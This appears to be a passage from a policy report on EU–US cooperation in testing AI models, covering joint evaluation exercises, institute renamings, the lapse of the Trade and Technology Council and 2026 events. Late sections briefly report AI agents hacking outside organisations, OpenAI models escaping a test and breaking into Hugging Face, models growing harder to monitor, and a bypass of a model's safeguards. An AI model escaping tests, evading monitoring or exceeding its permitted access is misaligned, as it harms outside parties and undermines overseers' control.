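The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in October and November 2024 on Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks: school maths problems (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0) and a knowledge test in 14 languages (MMMLU). The American institute ran MMMLU alone and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

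The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* mentions "input" from other members without naming them, so the AI Office may have commented on the plans. But when the European Commission announced the San Francisco meeting, it took credit for a statement on risk assessment and did not claim any part in the test. The Commission described "complementary testing" among members as something the Network might eventually do.

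The maths scores are the best public example of why two laboratories can get different results for the same model. The US team measured 96.4%, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%, although all three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so the Singaporean team counted about 86 fewer correct answers than the US team, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

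The teams exchanged code and output logs and found two causes. One was the token limit, which caps the length of the model's output (a token is a word or part of one). If the limit is too low, the text breaks off before the final answer. The other was parsing, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the text. For example, if the model correctly works out that a farmer earns $18 and finishes with "so she earns $18 on day 1", a program that takes the last number will extract 1 and mark the solution wrong. Once the teams had aligned their token limits and parsing, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American one.

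The reading scores also differed, but there was no bug to fix:

| Institute | Instructions to the model | Score on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Detailed and refined for this test, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Basic, with four worked examples | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | Basic, with no examples | 73.3 |

The score, F1, combines the share of an answer that is correct with the share of the correct answer that it includes. As in the hacking example, none of the scores is wrong, but the American one is closer to the model's best performance.

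Parsing errors and differences in instructions are quite different problems for the Joint Roadmap's aim of "interoperable" tests. Shared logs are enough to fix a parsing error, but the British could reproduce the American reading score only by rerunning the test with the American instructions. The Network described its aim in similar language to the Roadmap's, as "methodological interoperability", but the Americans were working on it with Britain and Singapore.

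### February 2025: both sides in one report

The second exercise, presented in Paris on 11–12 February 2025, had two strands. Singapore and Japan led the larger one, which tested whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists the EU among the participants but not the United States. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore tested two models in every language, and Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, though within about 10–15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest.

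In the cybersecurity strand, which matters more here, the British institute tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean. It allowed ten attempts at each task in each language, or 800 in all. It also ran 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark ten times each. Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes then examined the records of what the model had done. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits "input and analysis from members, including Australia, the US, Singapore and the European Commission".

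That half-sentence is the only public evidence that the two sides evaluated a model together. It means that officials from both probably commented on the same test and perhaps read the same transcripts. It doesn't describe what either side contributed, and the published account gives no success rate for either benchmark. Adan and colleagues rate the evidence for both roles as low. The Paris meeting was three weeks after the new US administration took office, so some of the American work may predate it.

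Having learned from the pilot, the institutes agreed on their prompts before the cybersecurity tests began and used the same software framework, Britain's Inspect. This saved them much of the work of reconciling results afterwards.

### July 2025: the AI Office runs tests

The third exercise tested agents, models that plan a task and carry it out over many steps with software tools. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, including the European Commission. The United States is not listed for either strand.

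Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages and ran each set once. On average, one agent behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. The AI Office has no recorded role in this strand.

It did, however, run the cybersecurity strand with Britain and Australia. They tested two open models, called E and F in the results, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. For the baseline, they ran ten attempts per task, or 1,190 per model, each with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7. (Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is.) The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score.

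The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one comparison, at a temperature of 1.0, Model E averaged 67.5% on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F averaged 56.5% and 8.2%. Removing a single software tool made little difference, because the agents usually found an alternative. Doubling the token limit to 5 million also produced almost no additional successes. Model E had reached the lower limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, but it was mostly repeating itself.

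Temperature was less straightforward. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's hardly moved. Seah and colleagues suspect two other settings. The testers had restricted Model F to the 64 likeliest tokens at each step, and cut that list further to exclude the least likely ones, whereas Model E had no such restrictions. Two laboratories could therefore report the same temperature and still not be running comparable tests. (UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account from the British institute, has the models the other way round. The detailed data point to Model E, so the labels in the summary are probably swapped.)

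The results also give real figures for the earlier example, in which Laboratory A allows one try at each hacking exercise and Laboratory B allows five. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, or 57%, on some attempts but not on others. If it solved these tasks half of the time, they would contribute about 28 points to its average of 56.5%, and tasks it solved every time would contribute the other 28 or so. A laboratory that counted any success in ten attempts would give full credit for both groups and report about 85%. That gap is smaller than in the invented example, but it would still be enough to take a model across a regulator's threshold.

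Some failures were caused mainly by errors in the tests. In one Intercode task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Many of those tasks could still be solved another way, so these figures overstate how many failures the faults caused. But a regulator who saw only the final score might have mistaken failures caused by test errors for evidence that a model was safe.

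The exercise was a step forward for the AI Office, which had probably not been ready for such tests a year earlier, but the Office's part in it was limited. Adan and colleagues class that part as "execution without design", because the Office ran and analysed tests but has no recorded role in writing the tasks or choosing how to score them.

### An American tool without American testers

The United States contributed indirectly to the July tests, in which the AI Office took part. According to a footnote in Seah and colleagues' report, the version of Cybench used in the tests and the accompanying agents came from CAISI, the renamed US AISI.

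In a narrow technical sense, this is what the Joint Roadmap's drafters had hoped for, a measurement tool that both sides could use. But it is poor evidence that the two institutes cooperated. CAISI had published the code online and a British-led team brought it into the exercise, so officials in Brussels and Washington did not need to speak to each other.

The United States was still in the Network. Its directors met in Vancouver that July, on the sidelines of a machine learning conference, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists both the United States and the European Commission among those present. The published accounts of the exercise do not explain why the United States did not take part in the testing.

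### Shared texts instead of shared tests

The EU and the US have had more success in agreeing on documents. The first was the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, which the AI Office coordinated with Britain for the San Francisco meeting. It sets out six aspects of a sound assessment, which should:

- produce findings that people can act on
- be transparent
- be comprehensive in scope
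- involve a range of stakeholders
- be repeated and revised over time
- be reproducible

The last of these proved demanding in the pilot, where three expert teams could not at first reproduce each other's scores on school maths. The statement also gave the AI Office a leading role in the Network when the Office was not yet running tests.

The Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting that CAISI hosted in San Diego. Britain took over as coordinator. The headline of Hersey and Yoo (2025), *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, places the change in a wider trend. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, and lists both the EU and the US as members.

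The US has since described its membership in more national terms. NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests". It also credits CAISI with founding the Network in November 2024, seven months before CAISI had that name. NIST still wants the members to agree on methods, and was pleased that their preliminary consensus resembled CAISI's draft guidance.

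The members published that consensus in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points, including that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, give the uncertainty in their results and check transcripts for errors. All three practices would have helped with problems that came up in the joint tests. The members could not agree on how much information evaluators should share about tests of dangerous capabilities, the tests on which two governments would most need to exchange information.

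The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a longer guide, *Best Practice* (2026), when its members met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide builds mainly on a NIST document, AI 800-2, but also cites the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to measure what they are supposed to measure. European regulators and American measurement scientists thus have a common reference, something the TTC's expert group on tools never published.

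The guide's advice on comparing results applies to both disagreements in the pilot. Evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, which would have prevented much of the disagreement over the maths scores. They may vary the prompts and settings to find the best a model can do, as the Americans did on the reading test, but they should document each change. British readers would then know why the American score was nine points higher.

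The guide does not cover agents, although it suggests that many of the same practices apply to them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists agentic capabilities as a priority for the Network's next guidance. The AI Office has already run tests of agents with Britain and Australia, and CAISI has written software for such tests.

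## What happened to each channel after January 2025

The AI Office and CAISI still belong to the Network, but there is little public record of the channels solely between the EU and the US after January 2025. Neither government appears to have announced an end to any of them. Six weeks after the inauguration, the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) predicted a similar outcome for the TTC in *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025). It argued that abolishing the council would require an official step by one side, and that the council was too little known, and mattered too little to the new administration, for anyone to take that step. PISM thought it most likely that American officials would ignore the meetings and the council would stop operating without being formally closed.

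### Signs of life

Four things help show whether a channel with no closing date is still active: when its members last met, when they last published something, who is responsible for it, and whether governments mention it in later official texts. Any one of these can mislead, because officials can hold calls they never announce, and governments may mention a dormant forum in a policy paper out of politeness.

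| Sign | TTC | Expert groups | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last known meeting | Ministers, 4–5 April 2024; senior officials, 16 September 2024 | No dates known | 11 July 2024 |
| Last known publication | Joint statement, April 2024 | Second list of terms, April 2024 | NIST's account of the July session |
| Responsible officials | Three of the five co-chairs left with the Biden administration; no successors found | Experts on terms named in 2024; members of the other two groups unknown | No permanent chairs found |
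| Later official mention | A footnote in an EU strategy, June 2025 | None found | None found |

By President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the TTC's ministers had gone nine and a half months without a meeting. They had never previously gone much more than eight. *From Cooperation to Anomie and Transaction in the Transatlantic Relationship* (2025), an article in the American Journal of International Law recent enough to cover that summer's trade deal, still gives April 2024 in a footnote as the date of the latest ministerial meeting. The same footnote uses the present tense for cooperation that "is pursued" in the TTC, so even a careful reader could think the council was still active.

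It is hardest to tell what happened to the expert groups. High-level policy papers seldom mention groups of this kind, so their absence from the 2025 texts is weak evidence that they stopped working. A better reason to think so is that their only real deadlines came from the ministerial meetings, which had stopped.

The best evidence of what happened to the Dialogue is the annex to the EU's June 2025 digital strategy, which lists the AI Office's partners in AI safety. It includes a signed arrangement with Singapore and "bilateral exchanges" with the institutes of Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Australia. It does not include the American institute, with which the Office had opened the Dialogue eleven months earlier. The US appears in the next column, among about a dozen countries and regions that are partners in AI safety generally. The omission probably isn't explained by the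 Commerce Department's renaming of the American institute two days before the strategy came out, because EU strategies take much longer than two days to clear.

A few commercial and apparently machine-written web pages describe new TTC work on AI in October and December 2025. A non-exhaustive search found no official record that supports them. The EU and US texts from summer 2025 are too early to show whether this work took place.

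### Washington changes course

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, on his first day in office. In July, the White House objected that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, archived in the AGORA database of AI policy documents). The revocation did not abolish the US AISI, which the Commerce Department had announced separately, but it removed the presidential instructions behind some of the institute's work.

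Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The German Marshall Fund commentary *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* quotes his best-known line, that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". *Low Trust* (Spatafora, Everts and Ekman, 2025), a volume from the EU's security studies institute, lists the speech among the year's shocks to transatlantic relations and describes it as an argument against EU technology rules. The United States also refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI, according to Fortune (2025). In Paris that same week, the Network presented the cybersecurity test to which both American and Commission experts had contributed.

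At this point it was unclear whether the US AISI would survive. Fortune reported fears that the administration would gut it, but said this would seem inconsistent with the views of Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, who had praised NIST's scientists and their AI work at his confirmation hearing.

In March, NIST gave new instructions to the outside scientists who work with it. According to GMF, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". This affected the substance of the earlier cooperation, because the Joint Roadmap was about trustworthy AI, which included fairness. Comparing a recruitment program's errors for older and younger applicants, for example, is a fairness test. An American scientist could still run that comparison, but NIST no longer listed fairness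 among the skills it sought.

Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on 23 July. Its chapter on diplomacy supports cooperation among "like-minded nations" but says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulations or vague "codes of conduct". It names the G7 and the OECD among the bodies concerned. The plan does not identify the codes, but the G7's code for AI developers is an obvious candidate, and TTC officials had begun drafting a code for the G7 at Luleå.

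The Action Plan also calls for NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework and delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The Joint Roadmap had used that framework, then in draft, to explain the American approach to risk. A revision would make the Roadmap's comparison of the EU and US approaches less accurate, but it would not break any promise to the EU, since the Roadmap left each side free to change its policies.

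### CAISI and foreign regulation

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives CAISI six tasks. Most concern testing and resemble the old institute's work. The last, however, is to represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and work with another part of NIST to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

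The Biden administration had also resisted European AI rules, seeking changes to the draft AI Act. Diplomats and trade officials can do such lobbying while scientists compare methods separately. But in June 2025, Lutnick assigned part of this lobbying to the scientists' own agency, whose natural counterpart in Brussels was the office that supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

This matters even for a narrow technical question, as in the hacking example. The same model can score well below the 50% threshold with one try per exercise and far above it with five. If the AI Office asked CAISI which number a test should allow, the answer could help determine whether an American company has to do more under European law, and CAISI has instructions to oppose unnecessary burdens of that sort. Its scientists might well recommend five, but if they recommended one, the Europeans would have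 some reason to wonder whether the advice was scientific or commercial. There is no public sign that the two bodies ever discussed such a question.

CAISI's mission allows talks with foreign officials. It requires CAISI to resist only foreign regulation that is "burdensome and unnecessary", and CAISI might reasonably count an agreed test as reducing a burden, since it could spare a company from running two different ones. Its staff also have to meet foreign officials to represent American interests abroad, as they do in the Network. Ministers had set up the Dialogue, however, for the two bodies to exchange scientific information, and an agency charged with resisting foreign rules has good reason to consider how a foreign regulator might use what it receives.

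Under Lutnick's statement, CAISI is also to be "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. This role gives CAISI another reason to avoid being seen as a source of evidence for Brussels. The US AISI had a similar reason, but it had no explicit instruction on foreign regulation.

### American testing under other names

Some observers thought the break in Washington was smaller than the rhetoric suggested. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement on an American advocacy group's website, MacKenzie welcomed the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In slides presented the same month, NIST told its advisory committee that the center would stay within the agency and work with its other AI programs (NIST, 2025).

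CAISI's list of tasks largely supports this reading. It kept the voluntary agreements with developers and was to lead unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. It was also to help write guidelines for measuring the security of AI systems. Its new tasks included assessing rival countries' models, including whether they might contain hidden backdoors.

The Action Plan, too, has more on evaluation than its critics might expect. Several of its proposals resemble things that the EU and US had once meant to do together:

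| Proposal in the Action Plan | Earlier EU–US counterpart |
|---|---|
| The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation invest in AI testbeds | Testbeds in the Joint Roadmap's draft of 7 November 2022, later removed |
| A NIST consortium develops "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics" | The shared hub of metrics and methods |
| CAISI convenes federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share lessons on evaluations | The Joint Roadmap's expert workshops |

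As described, the projects in the left-hand column are domestic. The meetings are for federal agencies and "the research community", with no mention of foreign governments.

GMF also sees continuity in the rest of the federal government. Two memos from the White House budget office require agencies to have human oversight and risk-management practices for "high-impact AI", in language similar to some Biden-era policies. GMF also notes that the Action Plan recommends guidelines and forensic benchmarks for deepfakes. This is close to the authentication of synthetic content, one of the three topics at the Dialogue's only known session, so the subject remained on the US agenda after the meetings ended. NIST's consortium of outside partners also has a new name, but NIST expects that "much of the Consortium's previous work will continue".

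This is decent evidence that American measurement work survived, at least on security, but much weaker evidence that the connection with Europe did. An American laboratory can test models for hacking ability as thoroughly as before without sending the AI Office any results. European officials could learn from CAISI's published guidance, as any member of the public could, but they would have no bilateral meeting in which to ask about it.

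### The EU plans without the TTC

The Commission did not publicly defend or abandon the TTC. In April 2025, Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, answered a question from a member of the European Parliament on the Commission's behalf (Kallas, 2025, *Parliamentary question*). She wrote that the EU remained committed to expanding cooperation with the United States on supply chains and "emerging technologies", but she did not mention the TTC, which had been created for that purpose.

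*An International Digital Strategy for the European Union*, which the European Commission published on 5 June 2025 with Kallas as co-author, mentions the EU–US Trade and Technology Council only once. It says that the EU "has developed" digital cooperation through Trade and Technology Councils, and a footnote explains that these are with the US and India. The strategy promises to deepen the EU's Digital Partnerships and Digital Dialogues, which are separate arrangements with countries such as Japan, Canada and Brazil. It also announces work on exchanges of semiconductor talent under the Indian council, but no work under the American one.

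Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also spoke of the councils as part of the past when she presented the strategy. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the International Digital Strategy* includes them in the EU's "long-standing history of cooperation". Carlsson and Strahm, reporting for Reuters, described the strategy as a move to offset turbulent ties with the United States.

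The annex to the Commission's document does, however, list a cyber dialogue with the United States as continuing, along with an early-warning system for disruptions in the supply of computer chips. The warning system was one of the TTC's better-known products, and it apparently continued without the council. Both sides need such warnings whoever is in office, whereas the AI groups had produced a list of terms that nobody had to maintain once it was published.

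Two months later, on 2 August 2025, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply, a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Office now needed good test methods more urgently, and NIST and CAISI were well placed to help. But helping had also become riskier for the Americans, because the EU might use any method they supplied to judge American companies.

### The trade statement of August 2025

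The EU and US published their most detailed agreement of the year on 21 August. The European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) has 19 points, on subjects including lobsters and labour rights. It mentions AI once, where the EU says it intends to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips. It does not mention AI evaluation, the AI Act, the AI Office, CAISI or the TTC.

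Some passages come close to AI evaluation. In one, the EU and the US promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the example they settle is network usage fees, charges on internet companies for the traffic they generate. In another, they commit to negotiating mutual recognition on cybersecurity, which could one day let a product tested on one side of the Atlantic be sold on the other without a second test. That is more ambitious than anything the TTC's AI groups attempted, but it appears in a point about telecommunications and radio equipment.

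Only the third passage, on standards, might eventually cover AI. In it, the EU and US commit to more technical cooperation between "EU- and US-domiciled standards development organisations" in sectors of mutual interest. Under the Joint Roadmap, the two sides had hoped to work through international bodies, above all ISO, which is based in Geneva and so is domiciled in neither place. Read literally, the new clause favours direct contact between European bodies such as CEN and CENELEC and private American ones. AI standards could fit under it if both sides wanted them to, but the only sector the passage names is cars.

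In 2025 the EU and US produced a long list of shared business that included neither the TTC nor its work on AI testing. The omission of AI evaluation need not have been deliberate, since trade negotiators were dealing with tariffs and had no particular reason to discuss benchmarks. But the TTC had also been a trade forum, and its ministers had put AI testing on the agenda at their first meeting.

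The dispute soon resumed when, in the last week of August, Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries that enforce regulations on large technology companies, according to Euronews (2025). The trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the EU's right to legislate but admitted that the two sides had not resolved their disagreements over digital oversight.

### Why the channels lapsed

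The change of policy in Washington, the tariff dispute and weaknesses in the channels themselves all contributed to what happened to the channels after January 2025, and the order of events helps to distinguish their effects.

The TTC's weaknesses were apparent before January 2025. At a European Parliament hearing in February 2024, Vestager said that its future "depends on the political will on both sides", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Dombrovskis wanted it to continue but did not ask for a permanent body. Agence Europe's *MEPs disappointed by lack of progress on trade issues with Washington* reports that committee members asked why there was still no deal on steel or critical minerals. Two months later, Table.Media's *Review of the EU-US TTC* (2024) summed up the council's record as "a policy of small steps". The Commission said only that both sides would reflect on the lessons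 learned, which Eunews (2024) observed revealed nothing about the council's future.

PISM reports that the Heritage Foundation, a think tank close to Trump, questioned the point of the TTC, that some Democrats also found it inefficient, and that observers expected a review of the council even if Kamala Harris had won the presidency. The TTC might well have survived such a review, though probably with changes.

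The tariffs came too late to have caused the first missed meeting. By PISM's reckoning the ministers should have met in late 2024 or early 2025. The United States reimposed duties on European steel on 12 March and announced a 20% tariff on EU goods on 2 April. What followed, as Spatafora and colleagues recount it, left little room for anything else:

| 2025 | US tariff on EU goods |
|---|---|
| 2 April | 20% announced |
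| 9 April | Cut to 10% after market turmoil |
| May | 50% threatened, then postponed |
| July | 30% announced by letter |
| 27 July | 15% ceiling agreed |

The departments that had co-chaired the TTC were responsible for much of this. In *Answer given by Mr Šefčovič on behalf of the European Commission*, Šefčovič (2025) said the Commission's priority was to avoid disruption to trade and find a negotiated solution. His answer is dated 3 June, the day Lutnick announced CAISI.

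A trade dispute need not stop technical work. Ministers adopted the Joint Roadmap in December 2022, during a bitter dispute over American subsidies for electric cars, and the AI text was one of the easier parts of the package. In 2022, however, both governments wanted the council to succeed. Spatafora and colleagues argue that by 2025 the damage went beyond any one dispute, because Europeans could no longer predict what Washington would do or rely on it to keep an agreement. That would matter for testing as well, because a laboratory that shares its hacking exercises has to trust the recipient not to leak them. If they leaked, developers could train their models on the answers, and the test would be worthless.

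The change in American policy best explains why nothing was restarted. It removed the officials who had built the channels, rejected much of the language they had used, and gave the testing body a mission that clashed with the AI Office's. For a time, the EU may also have had nobody to talk to. Marchal reports that early in Trump's term, a Commission representative told members of the European Parliament that negotiations with the EU were on hold because American departments were waiting for a decision on AI. The representative seems to have been talking about chip export restrictions, but officials with no settled policy on chips were unlikely to have had one on joint benchmarks.

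These causes affected each channel differently. The TTC could not function without ministers who wanted to attend, so the change of government was probably enough to stop it. The two expert groups on tools and risks had produced little by April 2024, and the new administration mainly removed their chance of recovering. The Dialogue is harder to judge. Nobody is known to have arranged a second session in the last six months of the Biden administration, when the politics were still favourable, so it was already weak before Lutnick changed CAISI's mission.

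Britain is a rough comparison. Like the United States, it refused to sign the Paris declaration, and within days it had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and disinformation from its work, as Fortune reported. Like CAISI, the British institute is not a regulator. Yet the Commission listed it among the AI Office's bilateral partners that June, and the two ran cybersecurity tests together in the exercise published in July. The shift from "safety" to "security" evidently did not stop the Europeans from working with it. Unlike CAISI, however, Britain's institute had no published instruction to guard against foreign regulation, and the British government, unlike the US government, was not threatening tariffs over the EU's digital rules.

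## Forms that renewed cooperation could take

Officials who want to resume the work could set up a new ministerial council, sign a memorandum between institutes, run joint tests within the Network, work through standards bodies or cooperate with the American states that regulate AI. All of these require some trust, which had declined by 2026. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, observes that the two sides' AI policies were gradually moving closer even as officials grew warier of each other. He sees the White House's attempt to annex Greenland early that year as the turning point, though it had nothing to do with technology. The distrust now hinders cooperation on nominally apolitical subjects, which would include AI testing.

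### The events of 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to switch both models off for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

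The dispute was partly about how to interpret a test. Anthropic understood that somebody had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the model had then found a few software flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without anyone bypassing their safeguards. The company and the government evidently had no agreed rule for whether to judge a model by all the dangerous things it can do or only by those that nothing already on the market can do.

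European governments had no part in the decision. Aerdts (2026), a Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, told parliament in August that the Dutch government had received no warning. The EU could not easily offer a second opinion on Mythos because it was still negotiating access for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency. Anthropic had tested Fable's safeguards with the American government and the British institute before launch, but it names no EU body among the testers.

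The EU's public response was conciliatory. On 15 June, Virkkunen said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and called for cooperation on powerful models (Xinhua, 2026, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*). She added that the episode showed why Europe needed technological sovereignty. Two days later, at the G7 summit in Evian, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the EU and the US should be "strong partners in AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*). Washington relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

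In September the EU looked for a wider group of partners. Von der Leyen called for international collaboration on testing the most advanced models and said she would invite their developers to talks, according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the Commission in calling for mandatory tests before release, common standards and shared reports on serious incidents, and suggested a new international body. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

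The US administration was open to some technical channels. That same month, it agreed with China to set up a line of communication for AI incidents, according to Euractiv's *China und die USA wollen nach dem Gipfeltreffen einen „Kommunikationskanal“*. There is no known equivalent with the EU.

By then the Commission could question American developers without Washington's help. In October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), its further questions covered how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

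However, it is unclear how far the Commission's powers cover models that escape from a test, because the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). American officials might have information about such incidents that the Commission can't demand. But no public report describes direct contact between the AI Office and CAISI outside the Network, although the two could have talked without announcing it.

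### What three think tanks propose

*The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, makes the strongest case for working together on evaluation. It describes four possible futures, which differ in whether general-purpose or specialised AI creates most of the economic value and in how open the most advanced models are. It then considers which of five kinds of cooperation with Europe would serve American interests in each future. Two are likely to serve those interests in all four: making evaluation, testing and standards interoperable, and securing the supply of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips.

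Evaluation would do well in this exercise because cooperation on it would be useful in each scenario. If a few closed models dominate, both governments will need to interpret the same companies' test results. If advanced models are open, regulators on both sides will test the same files. If specialised products dominate, a company that sells medical software in both markets will save money by testing it once.

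Giambertoni measures strategic value to the United States, though, and an administration may care more about other things. She also finds that existing institutions have not produced a durable partnership that is partly protected from short-term politics. The Commerce Department issued its June order less than four weeks before she published.

GMF focuses more on how to get US officials to listen. It advises Europeans to choose narrow subjects and present them as work on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, children's safety or privacy, avoiding the label "AI safety". Some evidence supports this approach. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws exempts child safety protections, and CAISI kept its cybersecurity work when the word "safety" was dropped from its name.

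The events of June complicate this advice, because Washington cut off its allies over cybersecurity, a subject that matters to both governments. Presenting a project as security work may win it support but also make its results more secret. Projects on children's safety would largely avoid this problem, but they would leave out most of the tests of dangerous capabilities that the AI Office needs.

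In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Calcara and Meyers (2026) doubt that AI is the best place to start. They point out that American policy is unpredictable, EU countries disagree about China, and Washington gives little weight to its allies' interests. They see more promise in legacy chips, the older types found in cars and household appliances, because both sides have industries to protect from Chinese competition. On AI, they recommend joint planning for possible security risks and regular dialogue to avoid surprises.

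Two months later, the June order fitted that description of American policy well. A regular dialogue might have given European governments some warning, but only if American officials had wanted to use it. Even the letter containing the order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., did not explain the security concern in detail.

Calcara and Meyers disagree with RAND less than their conclusion suggests. They write mainly about export controls, which they expect to become less effective as AI capabilities spread through models and software. Cooperation on standards and monitoring would then become more important. They consider a grand political agreement on AI unfeasible, but two laboratories can compare scores without one.

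### The five forms compared

| Form | What it needs | Main advantage | Evidence on changes of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial council | Ministers on both sides who want to attend | Gives officials deadlines | The TTC stopped meeting |
| Memorandum between institutes | Two signatures and staff to carry it out | Can specify a test | Washington restricted Britain's early access to models, then relented |
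| Joint tests in the Network | Testers, computers and a model everyone can use | Both sides are already members | The US stayed, but has no recorded test runs since 2024 |
| Standards bodies | Experts who can attend for years | Governments need not sign anything | Both sides endorsed such work in August 2025 |
| Contacts with US states | Willing state officials | Some states have AI laws to enforce | The White House cannot dismiss state officials, but is challenging state laws |

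**A ministerial council** can achieve the most when it works, because ministers can set deadlines. They did so for the TTC's digital identity experts but not for its AI groups. However, a council depends on political leaders, and Calcara and Meyers think the TTC is unlikely to return in its previous form.

Washington also has its own forum, Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the AI and chip supply chain that it announced in December 2025. As of April 2026 the EU was not taking part, though Sweden and Greece had joined. The Netherlands had been reluctant to join an alliance that sidelined the EU, but it signed that summer (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance*, 2026). In November, Euronews reported on a dispute that probably concerns the same alliance (*Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance*, 2026). A forum that European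 countries join one at a time is poorly suited to AI testing, because the Commission, not the member states, supervises general-purpose models.

**A memorandum** is easier to conclude and can be more specific. The one between the US and Britain, for example, promised a joint test. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), summarising a Telegraph story, reports that the Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models before release, but had dropped the request by October 2026. The memorandum evidently did not prevent the request, but Britain had a working laboratory that could use the access once the restriction ended.

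CAISI has also become a more useful partner in one respect, because by May 2026 the administration was rebuilding early model testing through it, under pressure from national security concerns. The commentary *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* describes this as a course correction rather than a stable doctrine, so the policy could change again. Congress could make the center more stable by passing the bill that would write it into law. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and that von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss AI governance with Congress, though she expects it to take time.

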